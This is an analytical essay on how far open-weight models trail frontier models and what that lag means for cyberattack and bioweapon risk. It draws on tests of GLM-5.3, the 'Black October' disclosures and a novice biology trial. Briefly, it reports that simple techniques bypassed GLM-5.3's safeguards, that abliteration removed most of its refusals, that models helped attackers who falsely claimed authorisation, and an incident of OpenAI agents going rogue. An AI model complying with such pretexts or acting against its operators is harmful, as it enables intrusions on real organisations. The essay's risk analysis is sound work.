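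Researchers at the security company Graphistry suggested that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 might be an illegal distillation of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat*. They haven't proved it, and Z.ai did not respond to Axios. Z.ai isn't among the three companies Anthropic accuses.

If distillation matters as much as Anthropic thinks, the leading laboratories can lengthen the lag by checking customers more carefully, looking for thousands of accounts sending similar requests, and limiting their most dangerous models to a few trusted users. These measures make it harder for competitors to collect the models' answers and train on them, but limiting access also means that fewer defenders can use the models.

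### Theft, chips and the choice to publish

If someone stole a frontier model's weights and published them, the lag would shrink to the time the theft took. If this happened on the day the model became dangerous, *L* would be zero, and a protection that took twelve months to put in place would leave twelve months of exposure.

Chips work in the opposite direction, because American companies are building data centres with millions of processors while export controls and weaker domestic production limit the Chinese laboratories' supply. Epoch thinks the gap is unlikely to narrow much over the next two or three years, though smuggled chips and rented computing power could help the followers, and China may eventually make enough good chips of its own. Laboratories with more computing power can also run more copies of their best models to speed up their research, which could widen their lead even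 if the gap in computing power stays the same.

Statements from people in the industry are mixed on whether Chinese AI is catching up with American AI. Z.ai's Tang Jie, quoted by Epoch in April 2026, said the gap might actually be widening. By June he was saying his company would probably have an open model rivalling Anthropic's Fable by the end of the year. In May Dario Amodei put China six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous hacking abilities. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reports that ten weeks later Moonshot released a model that rivalled the best American ones on key benchmarks. This is consistent with Amodei's estimate, because a model can match its rivals at programming and still be well behind them at hacking.

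This matters for the public only if somebody publishes the weights, and companies change their minds about doing so. In 2024 Mark Zuckerberg wrote an essay in favour of open models. By early 2026 Meta reportedly planned to keep its next generation closed, then said it would "eventually" offer open versions. Baidu went from closed to open after the success of R1, while Alibaba has shown signs of becoming more closed. The lag depends on the most capable developer that still publishes. If the developers that publish are five, nine and fourteen months behind, the lag is five months, and persuading the other two to stop doesn't change it. If the first one stops, the lag rises to nine months.

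### Abilities that appear after release

The estimates compare models as they were when tested, but people can keep improving a published model for years. The comments under *We Have No Plan for Preventing Loss of Control in Open Models* include an argument about what this means for Llama 3 405B, a Meta model that people later found they could turn into a reasoning model by fine-tuning it on about 1,000 worked examples.

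The commenter who raised this concludes that a release should be judged by the computing power used to train the model and by its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, not by what people can get the model to do today. Both reflect what the model has already learned, including things nobody yet knows how to bring out. Another commenter replied that perplexity would never catch on with policymakers and that a limit on training compute would come too late for Llama 3.

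The first commenter is right that a model can later exceed its release-day score. But old models won't necessarily keep up, because new techniques also improve newer models, and a method that teaches Llama to reason can't supply knowledge Llama never had. In the unprotected-time formula, *L* can therefore end without any new release, on the day somebody publishes a better method.

Small changes to a test can affect a model's score. In its mathematics tests, CAISI used a prompt recommended by Z.ai, and scores were 5–10% lower without it. AISI says it made no special effort to get the most out of the open models, so it probably slightly underestimates them. An attacker who spends a month on one model may get better results from it than either institute did.

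### Long tasks

On long tasks, the error is in the opposite direction. AISI's short tasks each test one skill, such as finding a flaw in a website. Its longer tests, called cyber ranges, are simulated networks that a model has to attack from start to finish. One range, "The Last Ones", has about 20 machines and 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would take about 20 hours to complete it.

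GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, ending up about level with Opus 4.5. DeepSeek V4-Pro, which was five months behind on the short tasks, did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model seven months older that was never at the frontier. An open model can therefore look four months behind on hour-long tasks and much further behind on longer ones. AISI treats this as weaker evidence because it has few ranges and can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks the skill to hack the next machine or because it loses track of its plan.

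Better agent software might fix a model that loses track, but it would do much less for one that lacks the skill. The ranges also have no defenders trying to stop the attack, so a real network could be harder for every model.

Open models may take longer than the headline figures for their lag suggest to become capable of causing a catastrophe that requires weeks of independent work. That extra delay may not apply when a person needs only a few good answers from a model and can do the rest.

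### The computing power to use a model

Even when an open model catches up, most people can run only a few copies. AISI estimates that, at advertised prices, a long attack of 100 million tokens costs about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with about $85 for Opus 4.6. Almost any criminal can afford that, but running a thousand GLM-5.2 agents that each use 100 million tokens a day would cost nearly $17 million a year, and running a million would cost nearly $17 billion.

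A runaway system that has to pay for its own growth would face the same costs. A single good attack is cheap by comparison, and Ament and colleagues put the cost of theirs at about $1,000.

The largest open models also need rented or expensive processors, which gives cloud companies some chance to notice how they are being used. Models that fit on a consumer graphics card are further behind. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* found in 2025 that these models match the frontier within a year or less. A lag closer to a year may be the right estimate for harm that someone plans at home and wants to keep entirely private.

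Lack of skill also limits attackers. Jason Baker of GuidePoint Security told Axios in June that many of the AI-written attacks researchers had seen in use weren't very good, and that criminals wanted to use AI on a large scale but didn't yet have the skill. That gives defenders more time than the lag alone, though better agent software could take away the extra time.

### What a change in the lag would mean

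Recent estimates show no consistent trend. In October 2025 Epoch AI put the general lag at three months, averaged over nearly three years, so the four months it found in early 2026 is a slight increase. Over roughly the same period, AISI's estimate of the lag in hacking fell from 6–10 months to 4–7 months. An Epoch estimate from 2024 was higher, at about a year with a range of 5 to 22 months, but it used a different method, so comparing it with the later figures can't show that the lag has shrunk.

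SemiAnalysis, an industry analysis firm, describes a cycle in which a leading lab makes a breakthrough, such as reasoning models, and jumps ahead until the others work out how it was done. It therefore thinks looking for one trend is a mistake. If it is right, defenders have more time than the average lag suggests after a breakthrough, and less just before the next one. This would support the optimistic view if new dangers mostly arrive with breakthroughs, because the lead would be longest when people need it.

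The jump in hacking ability in April 2026 will test whether the lag of four to seven months still holds. If it does, an open model should match Mythos Preview on AISI's tests between August and November 2026. If none does so until well into 2027, the leaders can widen their lead in an important capability, and the case for relying on them gets stronger. That case would be weaker if an open model matched Mythos Preview on the long cyber ranges as well as the short tasks, especially if the model came from a laboratory with a tenth of the computing power.

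But a longer lag supports the optimist's case only if it exceeds the time needed to put protections in place. If the lag grew from five months to ten, defenders would have time for a protection that takes eight months, but people would still be exposed for more than a year to a danger that takes two years to guard against. The optimist could also be right even if the lag never grows, provided frontier models help defenders finish protections in three months instead of twelve.

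## Cyber capability: what followed when an open model caught up in 2026

In April 2026, a leading laboratory withheld a dangerous model from general release. Defenders had access to it for several months before another company released a comparable model that anyone could download. Hacking is the only field where this whole sequence has happened so far. If aligning the strongest models is enough in any field, it should be enough in this one, because software owners can copy a repair to every machine at almost no cost.

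### The head start

A vulnerability is a flaw that lets an outsider misuse a piece of software, and an exploit is a working way of doing so. On 7 April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it describes as the first AI model able to build sophisticated exploits from start to finish on its own. The company withheld the model from commercial release and instead launched Project Glasswing (Chmura, 2026, *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*), in which organisations it trusted used the model to search important software for vulnerabilities. Fasano and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, say the project found more than 10,000.

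That figure is the number of flaws found, but users are protected only after the owner fixes a flaw and they install the fix. Nobody knows how many of the 10,000 flaws an attacker would have found and used.

In *The Next Mythos Moments*, Leicht and Phillips-Robins (2026) nonetheless consider Mythos a fairly easy case. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, and the security company Palo Alto Networks used the model privately to fix their software first, and defenders might have needed only a few weeks.

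The US government interrupted the head start in June, when it banned access to Mythos worldwide and blocked the public release of OpenAI's latest model. It lifted both restrictions at the end of the month. A ban like that can take the strongest model away from defenders too, and it does nothing to slow a Chinese company training an open one.

### GLM-5.3 and the people who tested it

In August Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 and said the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws that it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it strengthened the safeguards. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reports that Z.ai had deliberately let the model practise hacking in controlled environments. Z.ai gave selected security partners early access, an arrangement similar to Glasswing but much shorter. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this temporary limit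 with the permanent one at OpenAI and Anthropic, where organisations must register to use the models best at exploiting flaws.

Z.ai argues that open-source developers and small security teams need advanced defensive tools too, and that a few closed-model companies shouldn't control them. The journalists Baptista and Chen report that Z.ai added systems to screen requests and monitor the model's work, and trained the model to reject malicious tasks. Of these safeguards, only the training is built into the released weights, and Z.ai admitted that it could not control how people changed or used those weights.

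CAISI published its assessment on 17 September. It called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for hacking so far and put it about four months behind the leading American systems, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*.

Anthropic's assessment followed on 29 September. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports the main result, from a test on real flaws in Google's Chrome browser. GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. The difference is very little evidence that Mythos Preview is better, because chance would produce a gap at least that large more than half the time if the two models were equally good.

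On a harder test of Anthropic's own, GLM-5.3 succeeded at 4% of the tasks and Mythos Preview at 6%. Two other leading open models, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, succeeded at none, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities*. So in September only one of these three open models had the ability, but one is enough to make it publicly available.

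The security research firm Irregular ran longer simulated attacks with several stages. GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 at least once, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed 9 of 10 in a similar but not identical test. This agrees with AISI's finding that open models fall further behind on long tasks. According to Qazinform's *Chinese AI model raises cybersecurity concerns in new tests*, Irregular also found that code GLM-5.3 had memorised contributed to about 80% of the successful bug-finding runs it examined. A bug found by remembering a program's code is as useful to an attacker as one found by analysing it, but memory doesn't help with a company's private software.

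GLM-5.3's safeguards fell far short of its capabilities. In Anthropic's simulated tests, simple techniques got past them between 64% and 100% of the time, while the same attacks did not succeed against safeguarded Claude models. The official version of GLM-5.3 refused plain harmful requests about as often as Anthropic's own models did. After Anthropic abliterated it (modified the model to suppress refusals), the refusal rate fell to 6%.

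Anthropic competes with Z.ai, sells closed models, is considering a stock market listing, and wants regulation that might burden companies like Z.ai more than itself. The comparison with Mythos Preview needs the most caution because few outsiders had access to Mythos and could repeat it. But others support the broader finding too. Z.ai advertised the model's hacking ability, CAISI and Irregular confirmed much of it, and Irregular saw no refusals on its offensive tasks.

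### Repairs that tell attackers where to look

A head start helps much less with flaws that defenders are currently repairing. When a program is open source, the fix usually becomes public before users receive the update, and the time in between is called the patch gap.

Ament and colleagues at Epoch AI studied this gap in Firefox, which has about 200 million users, by imitating an unsophisticated hacker. They gave GLM-5.3 up to 48 hours and only the information available when each Firefox version came out. It succeeded against all six versions that Mozilla released between 17 September and 26 October, and its fastest attempt took 12 hours. A Firefox user would have exposed files on their computer just by opening the attacker's web page. No provider's safeguards interfered, although the researchers had described the work as a security exercise.

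The $1,000 cost of each attack doesn't include preparation. The whole Firefox project cost more than $100,000, including preliminary tests and building a realistic environment, and an attacker starting from nothing would have to pay part of that too. But the expensive part is getting the setup right, and once one group has done that, others can copy it.

Six successes in six attempts leave some uncertainty about how reliable the method is. A method that works only 61% of the time would succeed in all six attempts about once in every twenty sets of six. The attacks on the most recent versions also relied on an additional, unpublished flaw. Mozilla fixed it on 27 October after the researchers reported it, so the next attack should be harder.

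Similar attacks on Chrome failed, even though the researchers spent around $100,000 on computing. Anthropic's researchers got a smaller version, GLM-5.3-Flash, to build a Chrome exploit for $20.40, but they gave it information about publicly known flaws. That is easier, and the exploit works only against people who haven't updated Chrome.

The Firefox result still shows that a head start gives defenders only limited protection. Mozilla was one of the defenders that had used Mythos, yet a cheaper open model was able to exploit Firefox. The most direct remedy is to release updates faster. If developers publish repairs at random times but ship them to users once a week, an attacker who needs two days to build an exploit will have it ready before the update for five out of seven repairs, or 71%. An attacker who needs only 12 hours will be ready in time for 93%. With daily updates, the two-day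 attacker is always too late, and the 12-hour attacker is ready in time for half of the repairs.

Firefox and Chrome now both release updates weekly. Ament and colleagues doubt that this is fast enough, and suggest that developers keep fixes private until they can release them. But they explicitly make no claim about whether open models will favour attackers or defenders overall.

### Black October

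In the second half of October, so many serious flaws became public within a few days that people in the industry started calling the month "Black October". According to Sundararajan's *Black October*, a researcher reported weak keys on 17 October at eMudhra, an Indian company that issues the certificates browsers use to recognise genuine websites. An impostor could have used the keys to pose as a real site. Hindustan Times' *Is the internet still safe?* reports that one of these secret keys, which should have been more than a hundred digits long, was the number 4.

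On 21 October the PHP Foundation announced two flaws in PHP, a programming language that around 70% of websites use. The flaws, soon nicknamed PHP2Shell, could let a remote attacker take control of a server. GitLab, a platform programmers use to build software, fixed a flaw with the highest possible severity score, and Oracle fixed one in Java that scored almost as high.

The PHP repair went badly. The foundation had given website owners about 18 hours' notice to prepare, but somebody accidentally released a video that showed the flaw, and others used AI to work out the rest. A security company then published its own repair six hours early. Several European governments took websites offline because they could not be sure of updating them before attackers arrived. Volunteers did much of the repair work, and the first version of the repair did not cover older releases of PHP.

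Two groups of defenders found the PHP flaws using models other than GLM-5.3, which was an obvious candidate because its weights had been public for about two months. The AI firm Calif used OpenAI's frontier models, and Google's security company Wiz used its own. People had suspected since 2004 that such an attack was possible, but nobody had made one work. AI probably helped find the GitLab and Java flaws too, but it is less clear which models were used.

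Disclosures also began rising too early for GLM-5.3 to have caused the increase. Google's threat researchers found that disclosures doubled between January and July 2026, according to IT Brew's *How cybersecurity pros can handle a tide of AI-discovered vulnerabilities*. So Black October looks largely like a side effect of defence. People with strong models were finding old flaws faster than anyone could fix them, and a careless leak turned one of those discoveries into an emergency.

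The damage the flaws did is harder to determine. Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, said attempted attacks on PHP rose from thousands to millions after the leak. He told Reuters he had seen anecdotal evidence of actual break-ins. Hunt.io, which tracks hackers, said on 22 October that the criminals it followed seemed to have failed to build a working tool, according to The Straits Times' *AI-discovered bugs may soon trigger fresh disruptions, cyber experts say*. But Hindustan Times describes a widely shared demonstration of the attack as simple.

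Those reports cover only the first days. Daniel Stenberg, the lead developer of the file transfer program curl, thinks the flaws AI finds tend to be exotic and hard for criminals to use. Prince expects a couple of years in which "every single week it's going to feel like the sky is falling", but believes software will be safer afterward.

### Attacks traced to open models

The best-documented attacks with open models used models weaker than GLM-5.3. Unit 42, the research arm of Palo Alto Networks, studied 25 operations against at least 19 organisations in August and September. Help Net Security's *Attackers breached 10 organizations with an open-source AI pentest framework* (2026) reports that Chinese-speaking attackers, probably one person or a small team, got into or took data from 10 of the organisations. The targets included semiconductor companies, defence organisations and human rights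 groups. At an American teachers' union, the attackers gained access to more than a million member records.

The attackers used a modified copy of Cairn, a free software agent for testing security, and often typed little more than a website's name and a one-line goal. GLM-5.2 ran thirteen of the operations, and two versions of DeepSeek V4 ran the other twelve. The attackers claimed the work was authorised, and none of the models refused.

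Another free program, ARTEX, was used in three campaigns that researchers described in October. In one, a group linked to China targeted more than 200 organisations in under two weeks, mostly using DeepSeek, with a person giving the instructions throughout. The security company CrowdStrike confirmed that the attackers were active inside nine of the organisations, according to iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group*. ARTEX's developer withdrew the program because of the misuse, but copies still circulate.

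In the Cairn operations, AI increased the number of attacks without making them much cleverer. Unit 42 found that the attackers relied on weak passwords, old publicly known flaws and common mistakes, so ordinary precautions still work. But skilled people's time used to limit the number of targets, and in these operations one small team attacked 19 organisations within two weeks.

These cases don't all count equally against open weights. If the attackers used DeepSeek through its developer's hosted service, the failure was that service's weak safeguards. ARTEX can also connect to OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, so some of its users may not need an open model.

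None of this damage is close to a catastrophe, but it does show that a large spying campaign takes much less ability than Mythos has, since CAISI had rated GLM-5.2 about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6. Saxe makes this argument in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*. He thinks criminals gain most from an agent they can run privately and that helps at many stages of a break-in, even if it isn't brilliant at any of them. The Cairn attacks look a lot like this kind of use.

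### Whether an open Mythos would have been "fine"

A few weeks before Black October, Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models in the newsletter Interconnects, argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally published Mythos in April. He expected more security incidents, but thought they would be an acceleration of existing trouble. He cited GLM-5.3, which he thought had reached the same threshold as Mythos, and argued that little had visibly changed more than a month after Z.ai released its weights.

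In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) revisits the warnings he was answering. Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, had said in April that it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals or hostile states got hold of Mythos. Anthropic had written that if such cyber abilities spread, the fallout "could be severe". Lambert thinks language like this persuaded the federal government that Mythos was a cyber weapon.

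By 30 October he still largely stood by his claim but said he was nervous about it. He was no longer sure that "fine" was the right word for an expensive change that the whole software industry would have to make, and he gave more credit to safety researchers who had discussed the danger soberly. He also defended his claim by citing the Firefox experiment, arguing that an attacker with the exploit must still set up a web page and get people to visit it, and that several such steps must succeed before anyone is harmed.

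But GLM-5.3 is a poor test of what would have happened if Mythos had been open in April. By the time GLM-5.3's weights came out, defenders had been using Mythos for more than four months and had found thousands of flaws. If Mythos had been open, attackers would have started on the same day as defenders. A quiet September could mean that the warnings were exaggerated or that the defenders' head start worked. The second explanation would be good news for people who rely on frontier laboratories, and Lambert's evidence would then not support his claim.

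A month was also too short to see much. Unit 42's findings about attacks in August and September reached the press in November. The Daily Dot's *Is AI Making Cyberattacks Harder To Stop?* mentions attackers who tampered with a software company's update servers from April to July, an incident people were still discussing in October. If the time from an attack to its first public report averages three months and follows an exponential distribution, only about 15% of the attacks in the first month would be public by the end of that month.

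The more modest warnings have been more accurate so far. In April, Chmura predicted that over the following months attackers would more often exploit known flaws that owners had not yet fixed. The Cairn attackers did exploit such flaws, though two campaigns are too few to show how much the total rose.

### When more ability helps the defender

AI gives both attackers and defenders more ability. As both sides invest more, attackers can gain at first and defenders later, as Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe argued in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019).

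A small model shows how this works for software. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and attacker and defender each find any given flaw with probability *p*. The defender manages to repair a share *f* of the flaws it finds before anybody uses them. A flaw is useful to the attacker if the attacker has found it and the defender has not repaired it, so the expected number of useful flaws is

100 × *p* × (1 − *fp*)

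| Chance that each side finds a flaw (*p*) | All repaired in time (*f* = 1) | 90% repaired in time | 50% repaired in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 9 | 10 |
| 50% | 25 | 28 | 38 |
| 90% | 9 | 17 | 50 |
| 100% | 0 | 10 | 50 |

If defenders repair every flaw they find in time, better models make things worse until each side finds half the flaws, then make things better. If defenders repair only half of what they find, better models never help them. The turning point is at *p* = 1/(2*f*), where *p* is the share of flaws each side finds and *f* is the share of their finds that defenders repair in time. When *f* is below one half, the turning point is above 100% and can't be reached.

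The October emergencies suggest that *f* is now the weak point. Volunteers could not repair every version of PHP quickly enough, and Firefox users had to wait for updates that attackers could already read. False alarms also take up these people's time. The developers of curl stopped offering rewards for reported flaws because so many reports were poor or invented, and Google stopped accepting reports to one of its programmes on 1 October, according to TechRadar's *In open source cybersecurity, AI is kind of a problem*. More people to check and repair software might therefore help more than a model that finds more flaws.

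The same calculation can represent the defenders' head start. If defenders can find 90% of 100 flaws and repair them all in time, while attackers can find only 50%, attackers are left with 5 flaws they can use. When an open model lets attackers find 90% as well, that rises to 9. If Mythos had been released openly in April, both sides might have started at 50%, which would have left 25. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how Glasswing could have made a real difference and GLM-5.3 could still have made matters worse when it arrived.

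The formula may understate defenders' chances because it assumes that the two sides find flaws independently. Two separate groups found the PHP flaws at about the same time, after two decades in which nobody had found them. If models tend to find the same flaws, a defender who searches first leaves little for the attacker. But programmers keep writing new code with new flaws, and an attacker may need only one. By the formula, if each side had a 99% chance of finding each flaw and defenders made every repair in time, about one of the original 100 flaws would remain useful to the attacker on average, and the chance of at least one remaining would be 63%.

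Anthropic is also trying to avoid the race to find flaws. In October its researchers said they had checked more than 100 open-source software libraries with formal verification, which uses mathematics to prove that a program meets its requirements. They found bugs that trillions of test runs had missed. A proof covers only the requirements somebody wrote down, but even a stronger model can't find a violation of a requirement that has been proved.

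Open models are also useful to defenders. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 during the July attack by OpenAI's agents. Shen (2026), in *China’s Zhipu AI model contains hack after OpenAI models go rogue*, credits the model with containing the attack, while Axios says only that the company used it to investigate. Z.ai claims that its GLM models have found more than 2,400 flaws, over 1,000 of them serious, and it offers to scan open-source projects. In the two months after the July attack, the Cairn attackers also used GLM-5.2.

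A closed laboratory could give similar help to defenders it has approved in advance. That suits large companies with permanent security teams, but a small organisation that has just discovered a break-in can't wait for approval.

### The records that would settle it

Lambert and his critics could settle much of their argument if investigators recorded the same facts about every serious break-in: the exact model and version, whether the attackers rented it or ran it themselves, whether the flaw was already public, whether a fix existed, and how much of the work a person did. It would be especially useful to know whether the attackers had first tried a well-protected closed model and given up. If many had, safeguards at the leading laboratories were working and open models were undoing part of the benefit.

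Such records are rare. Unit 42 could count the Cairn operations by model, and Cairn logs each step. In the ARTEX campaign, CrowdStrike could not identify the second model the attackers used. Most victims see only the traffic that reaches their machines, which may look the same whichever model produced it.

Investigators would then have to compare periods before and after the release of GLM-5.3, and small differences would mean little. If serious attacks using previously unknown flaws rose from 20 in one quarter to 25 in the next, that could easily be chance. A rise from 20 to 40 would be hard to explain by chance, but closed models and better agent software might still have caused it.

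Comparing programs that Glasswing covered with similar programs that it did not could separate the danger of the model from the benefit of the head start. Suppose successful attacks rise from 20 to 30 on the covered programs and from 20 to 50 on the others. Glasswing would then appear to have prevented about 20 attacks, unless the attackers had moved to easier targets. Anthropic and its partners already have part of the data, because they know which programs they searched. They could publish the list and the date of each repair once users have had time to update.

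## Biological weapons: whether stronger AI helps the defender

Biological weapons are the hardest case for the view that aligning the strongest models is enough. One software repair can protect every machine within days because it is easy to copy, but people have to manufacture, transport and inject every dose of a vaccine. Meanwhile, a contagious germ copies itself and spreads without further effort from whoever released it. Defenders may therefore lose months to work that a model can't do for them, even if their model is much better than the attacker's.

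### How much of the defence an AI could speed up

Scientists in China published the genetic sequence of the COVID-19 virus in January 2020, and Moderna and the US National Institutes of Health settled the design of their vaccine about two days later. American regulators authorised it in December. Testing and manufacture took nearly all of those eleven months, so an AI that designed vaccines instantly would have saved about two days. A year after the authorisation, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose of any COVID vaccine.

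Suppose an outbreak begins with 100 infected people and the number doubles every five days. In 2021 the G7 countries backed a target of having vaccines ready within 100 days of identifying a new threat. Even if they met it, the outbreak would have doubled 20 times by then, to about 105 million people. If masks and cleaner indoor air lengthened the doubling time to 20 days, it would have reached only 3,200 people. Real epidemics don't grow this regularly, but protection that people already have when an outbreak begins can matter more than a faster vaccine.

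Masks, air filters and ventilation also work against airborne germs that nobody has identified yet. But replacing the ventilation in a country's schools and offices takes years. If open models trail the most capable ones by five months and the building work takes five years, those buildings would be unprotected for about four and a half years.

Stronger AI could help more with detection. If it gave 20 days' more warning of the outbreak described above, perhaps by finding an unfamiliar virus in sewage samples, the response would start with a sixteenth as many cases. It could also help with diseases whose vaccines are hard to design. Researchers have tried for decades to make an HIV vaccine, and they designed the COVID vaccine quickly only because they had already spent years studying related viruses. A good enough model might do that groundwork for every important family of viruses, so that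 companies could test candidate vaccines before an attack.

The attacker has to work in the physical world too. Making a biological weapon takes time, equipment and practice, and most attempts by amateurs would probably fail. Defenders therefore have more time than the epidemic arithmetic suggests, provided governments pay for protection before an attack. They can use a frontier model for warnings and planning, but someone still has to buy protective equipment such as masks.

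### 153 novices in a laboratory

A model that answers questions about viruses well may still be of little use to someone who has never worked in a laboratory. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this with 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had almost no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned participants to use either the internet alone or the internet and language models. Participants worked for eight weeks without human guidance on tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus as a stand-in. The judges didn't know which group each sample came from.

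Four of the 77 people with language models (5.2%) completed the core sequence, compared with five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%). With so few successes, the result is very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two groups' success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models might have cut the success rate by three-quarters or raised it from 6.6% to about 17%. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

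Other measures suggest a small benefit. In the group with models, 69% grew cells successfully, compared with 55% of the others, and they did so about six days sooner. More of them reached 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. After seeing the results, the researchers added an analysis that pooled all the tasks. It estimated a 1.4-fold improvement on a typical task, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

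The models often gave wrong answers when participants had to choose pieces of DNA, and a novice would have had trouble noticing. Both groups said YouTube had helped them most, more than any single model. People who used the models more were no more likely to succeed at growing cells, though 40% of the group never uploaded a picture of their work to a model.

The trial ran from June to August 2025 and began with models such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions. Today's strongest models are more than a year newer. Hong and colleagues caution against treating the result as a worst case, because later systems make fewer mistakes with genetic sequences and people are getting better at using them. However, the trial supplied the laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain.

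### People who already know some biology

Trained biologists may be a greater concern than novices, because they can tell a good answer from a bad one and need help with fewer steps.

In April 2026 SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested an early version of GPT-5.5 on its Virology Capabilities Test, whose questions are about fixing laboratory experiments that have gone wrong. The model scored 52%, higher than every human expert who had taken the test. Expert virologists with internet access average 22.1% on questions in their own specialities, according to Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*. In open-ended conversations, the model also proposed a series of experiments that largely matched a study its questioners had not yet published.

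The conversations suggested that GPT-5.5's refusals would limit what a novice could get from it. But SecureBio thought an experienced person might still use its high-level advice to find a project's main obstacles and choose a direction. Anthropic found a similar pattern in tests for its 2026 Mythos Preview system card. PhD biologists scored 0.64 out of 1 on written plans when they had AI and 0.37 when they had only the internet, though even the best plans were not fully workable.

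All of this evidence about experts comes from written work. No published trial seems to have compared trained biologists with and without AI in a laboratory, even though they are probably the first people AI could bring to a dangerous level. There are far fewer of them than novices, which limits the number of possible attackers, but each one may be more likely to succeed.

### OpenAI's attempt to make its own model dangerous

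Before publishing its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tried to find out how much harm an attacker could do with it. OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* describes how the company fine-tuned the model on tasks related to creating biological threats and let it browse the web. Most tests measure a model as its developer releases it, but this one measured what somebody with skill, money and bad intentions might turn it into. That is the right thing to test when a model's weights are public, because nobody can recall them.

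The modified model did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged to be below its "High" level of biological risk. OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss would at most slightly increase the biological ability available in open models, which was one reason it released the model.

Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, reports that the larger version of gpt-oss scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's closed model on a test of practical knowledge and troubleshooting in biology. DeepSeek's R1 and Moonshot's Kimi K2, which were already free to download, did about as well.

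The result is weak evidence about the open models available now, because DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai have all published stronger ones since, including GLM-5.2 in June 2026 and GLM-5.3 in August. CAISI measured GLM-5.2 at 91% on the science questions of GPQA Diamond, whereas OpenAI had reported about 83% for o3. The two tests were run differently, and general science isn't weapons work, but open models may no longer be below o3 in biology. Fasano and colleagues' assessment of GLM-5.3 doesn't settle this, because it tested hacking. The Next Web reports that Z.ai published no safety framework for GLM-5.2.

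### Whether open models have crossed Anthropic's first line

Anthropic's first threshold for chemical and biological weapons covers models that could significantly help people with a basic technical education make and use known weapons. The second covers models that could help with new weapons capable of far more damage than past catastrophes. In May 2025 the company said it could no longer rule out that Claude Opus 4 had reached the first threshold, and in 2026 it judged that its models do reach it. In February 2026, according to Zhang, Anthropic also said it couldn't confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 could help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction, and warned that it might soon be impossible to rule out the next threshold.

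Steven Adler, who used to lead OpenAI's tests for dangerous abilities, argued in *Are We Ready for a ‘DeepSeek for Bioweapons’?* (2025) that other developers would soon match Opus 4 because Anthropic had no secret technique. Anthropic had tested a DeepSeek model earlier that year and found few safeguards on biology, but the model wasn't yet very capable in the subject.

GLM-5.2 may be the model Adler was expecting. SaferAI, whose tasks it never refused, found it only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 in hacking and biology. CAISI asked it questions that were more openly sensitive. GLM-5.2 answered fewer than other Chinese models did, but many more than American models did, and in more detail. CAISI didn't check whether the answers were correct, so its test measures the model's willingness to help, not its ability to help with a weapon. CAISI also left in place the model's trained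 refusals, which an attacker would remove.

If open models trail by six months to a year in biology, an open model should have matched Opus 4 between November 2025 and May 2026. SaferAI's finding fits this estimate, since a model a few months behind Opus 4.7 is probably ahead of Opus 4. So an open model has probably already reached the level of ability that first worried Anthropic. If the threshold is instead the ability of Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, an open model would reach it between August 2026 and April 2027, assuming a lag of four to twelve months.

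These dates could easily be wrong. AISI based its estimate of four to seven months on hacking, and a developer that trains its models intensively on hacking won't necessarily make them equally good at biology. Filtering the training data could also make a model worse at biology without making it worse at programming. SaferAI's comparison and CAISI's count of refusals are public, but there is no public test that directly measures whether an open model meets Anthropic's threshold.

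A model as capable as Opus 4 may also be less dangerous than it sounds. Opus 4 was one of the models in the trial with 153 novices, and the people who could use it were no more likely to complete the core sequence. Anthropic made its 2025 announcement as a precaution, when its tests could no longer show that the model was safe. Adler accepts that the company might have been wrong about the danger. He also notes that few people want to use biological weapons and that the materials may be harder to get than the knowledge, but he didn't find either thought very comforting.

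### Marginal risk and the choice of baseline

A release might look reckless to one careful researcher and harmless to another simply because they compare it with different things. Marginal risk is the difference between two levels of risk:

marginal risk = *R*(with the model) − *R*(without it)

Only the first term describes the new model. The second depends on what an attacker would use instead.

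Suppose a person with some training would have a 2% chance of making a dangerous germ with the help of a new open model. (All the figures in the table are invented.)

| What the attacker would otherwise use | Chance of success without the new model | What the release adds |
|---|---|---|
| The internet and textbooks | 1.0% | 1.0 percentage point, which doubles the chance |
| The best open model already available | 1.8% | 0.2 percentage points |
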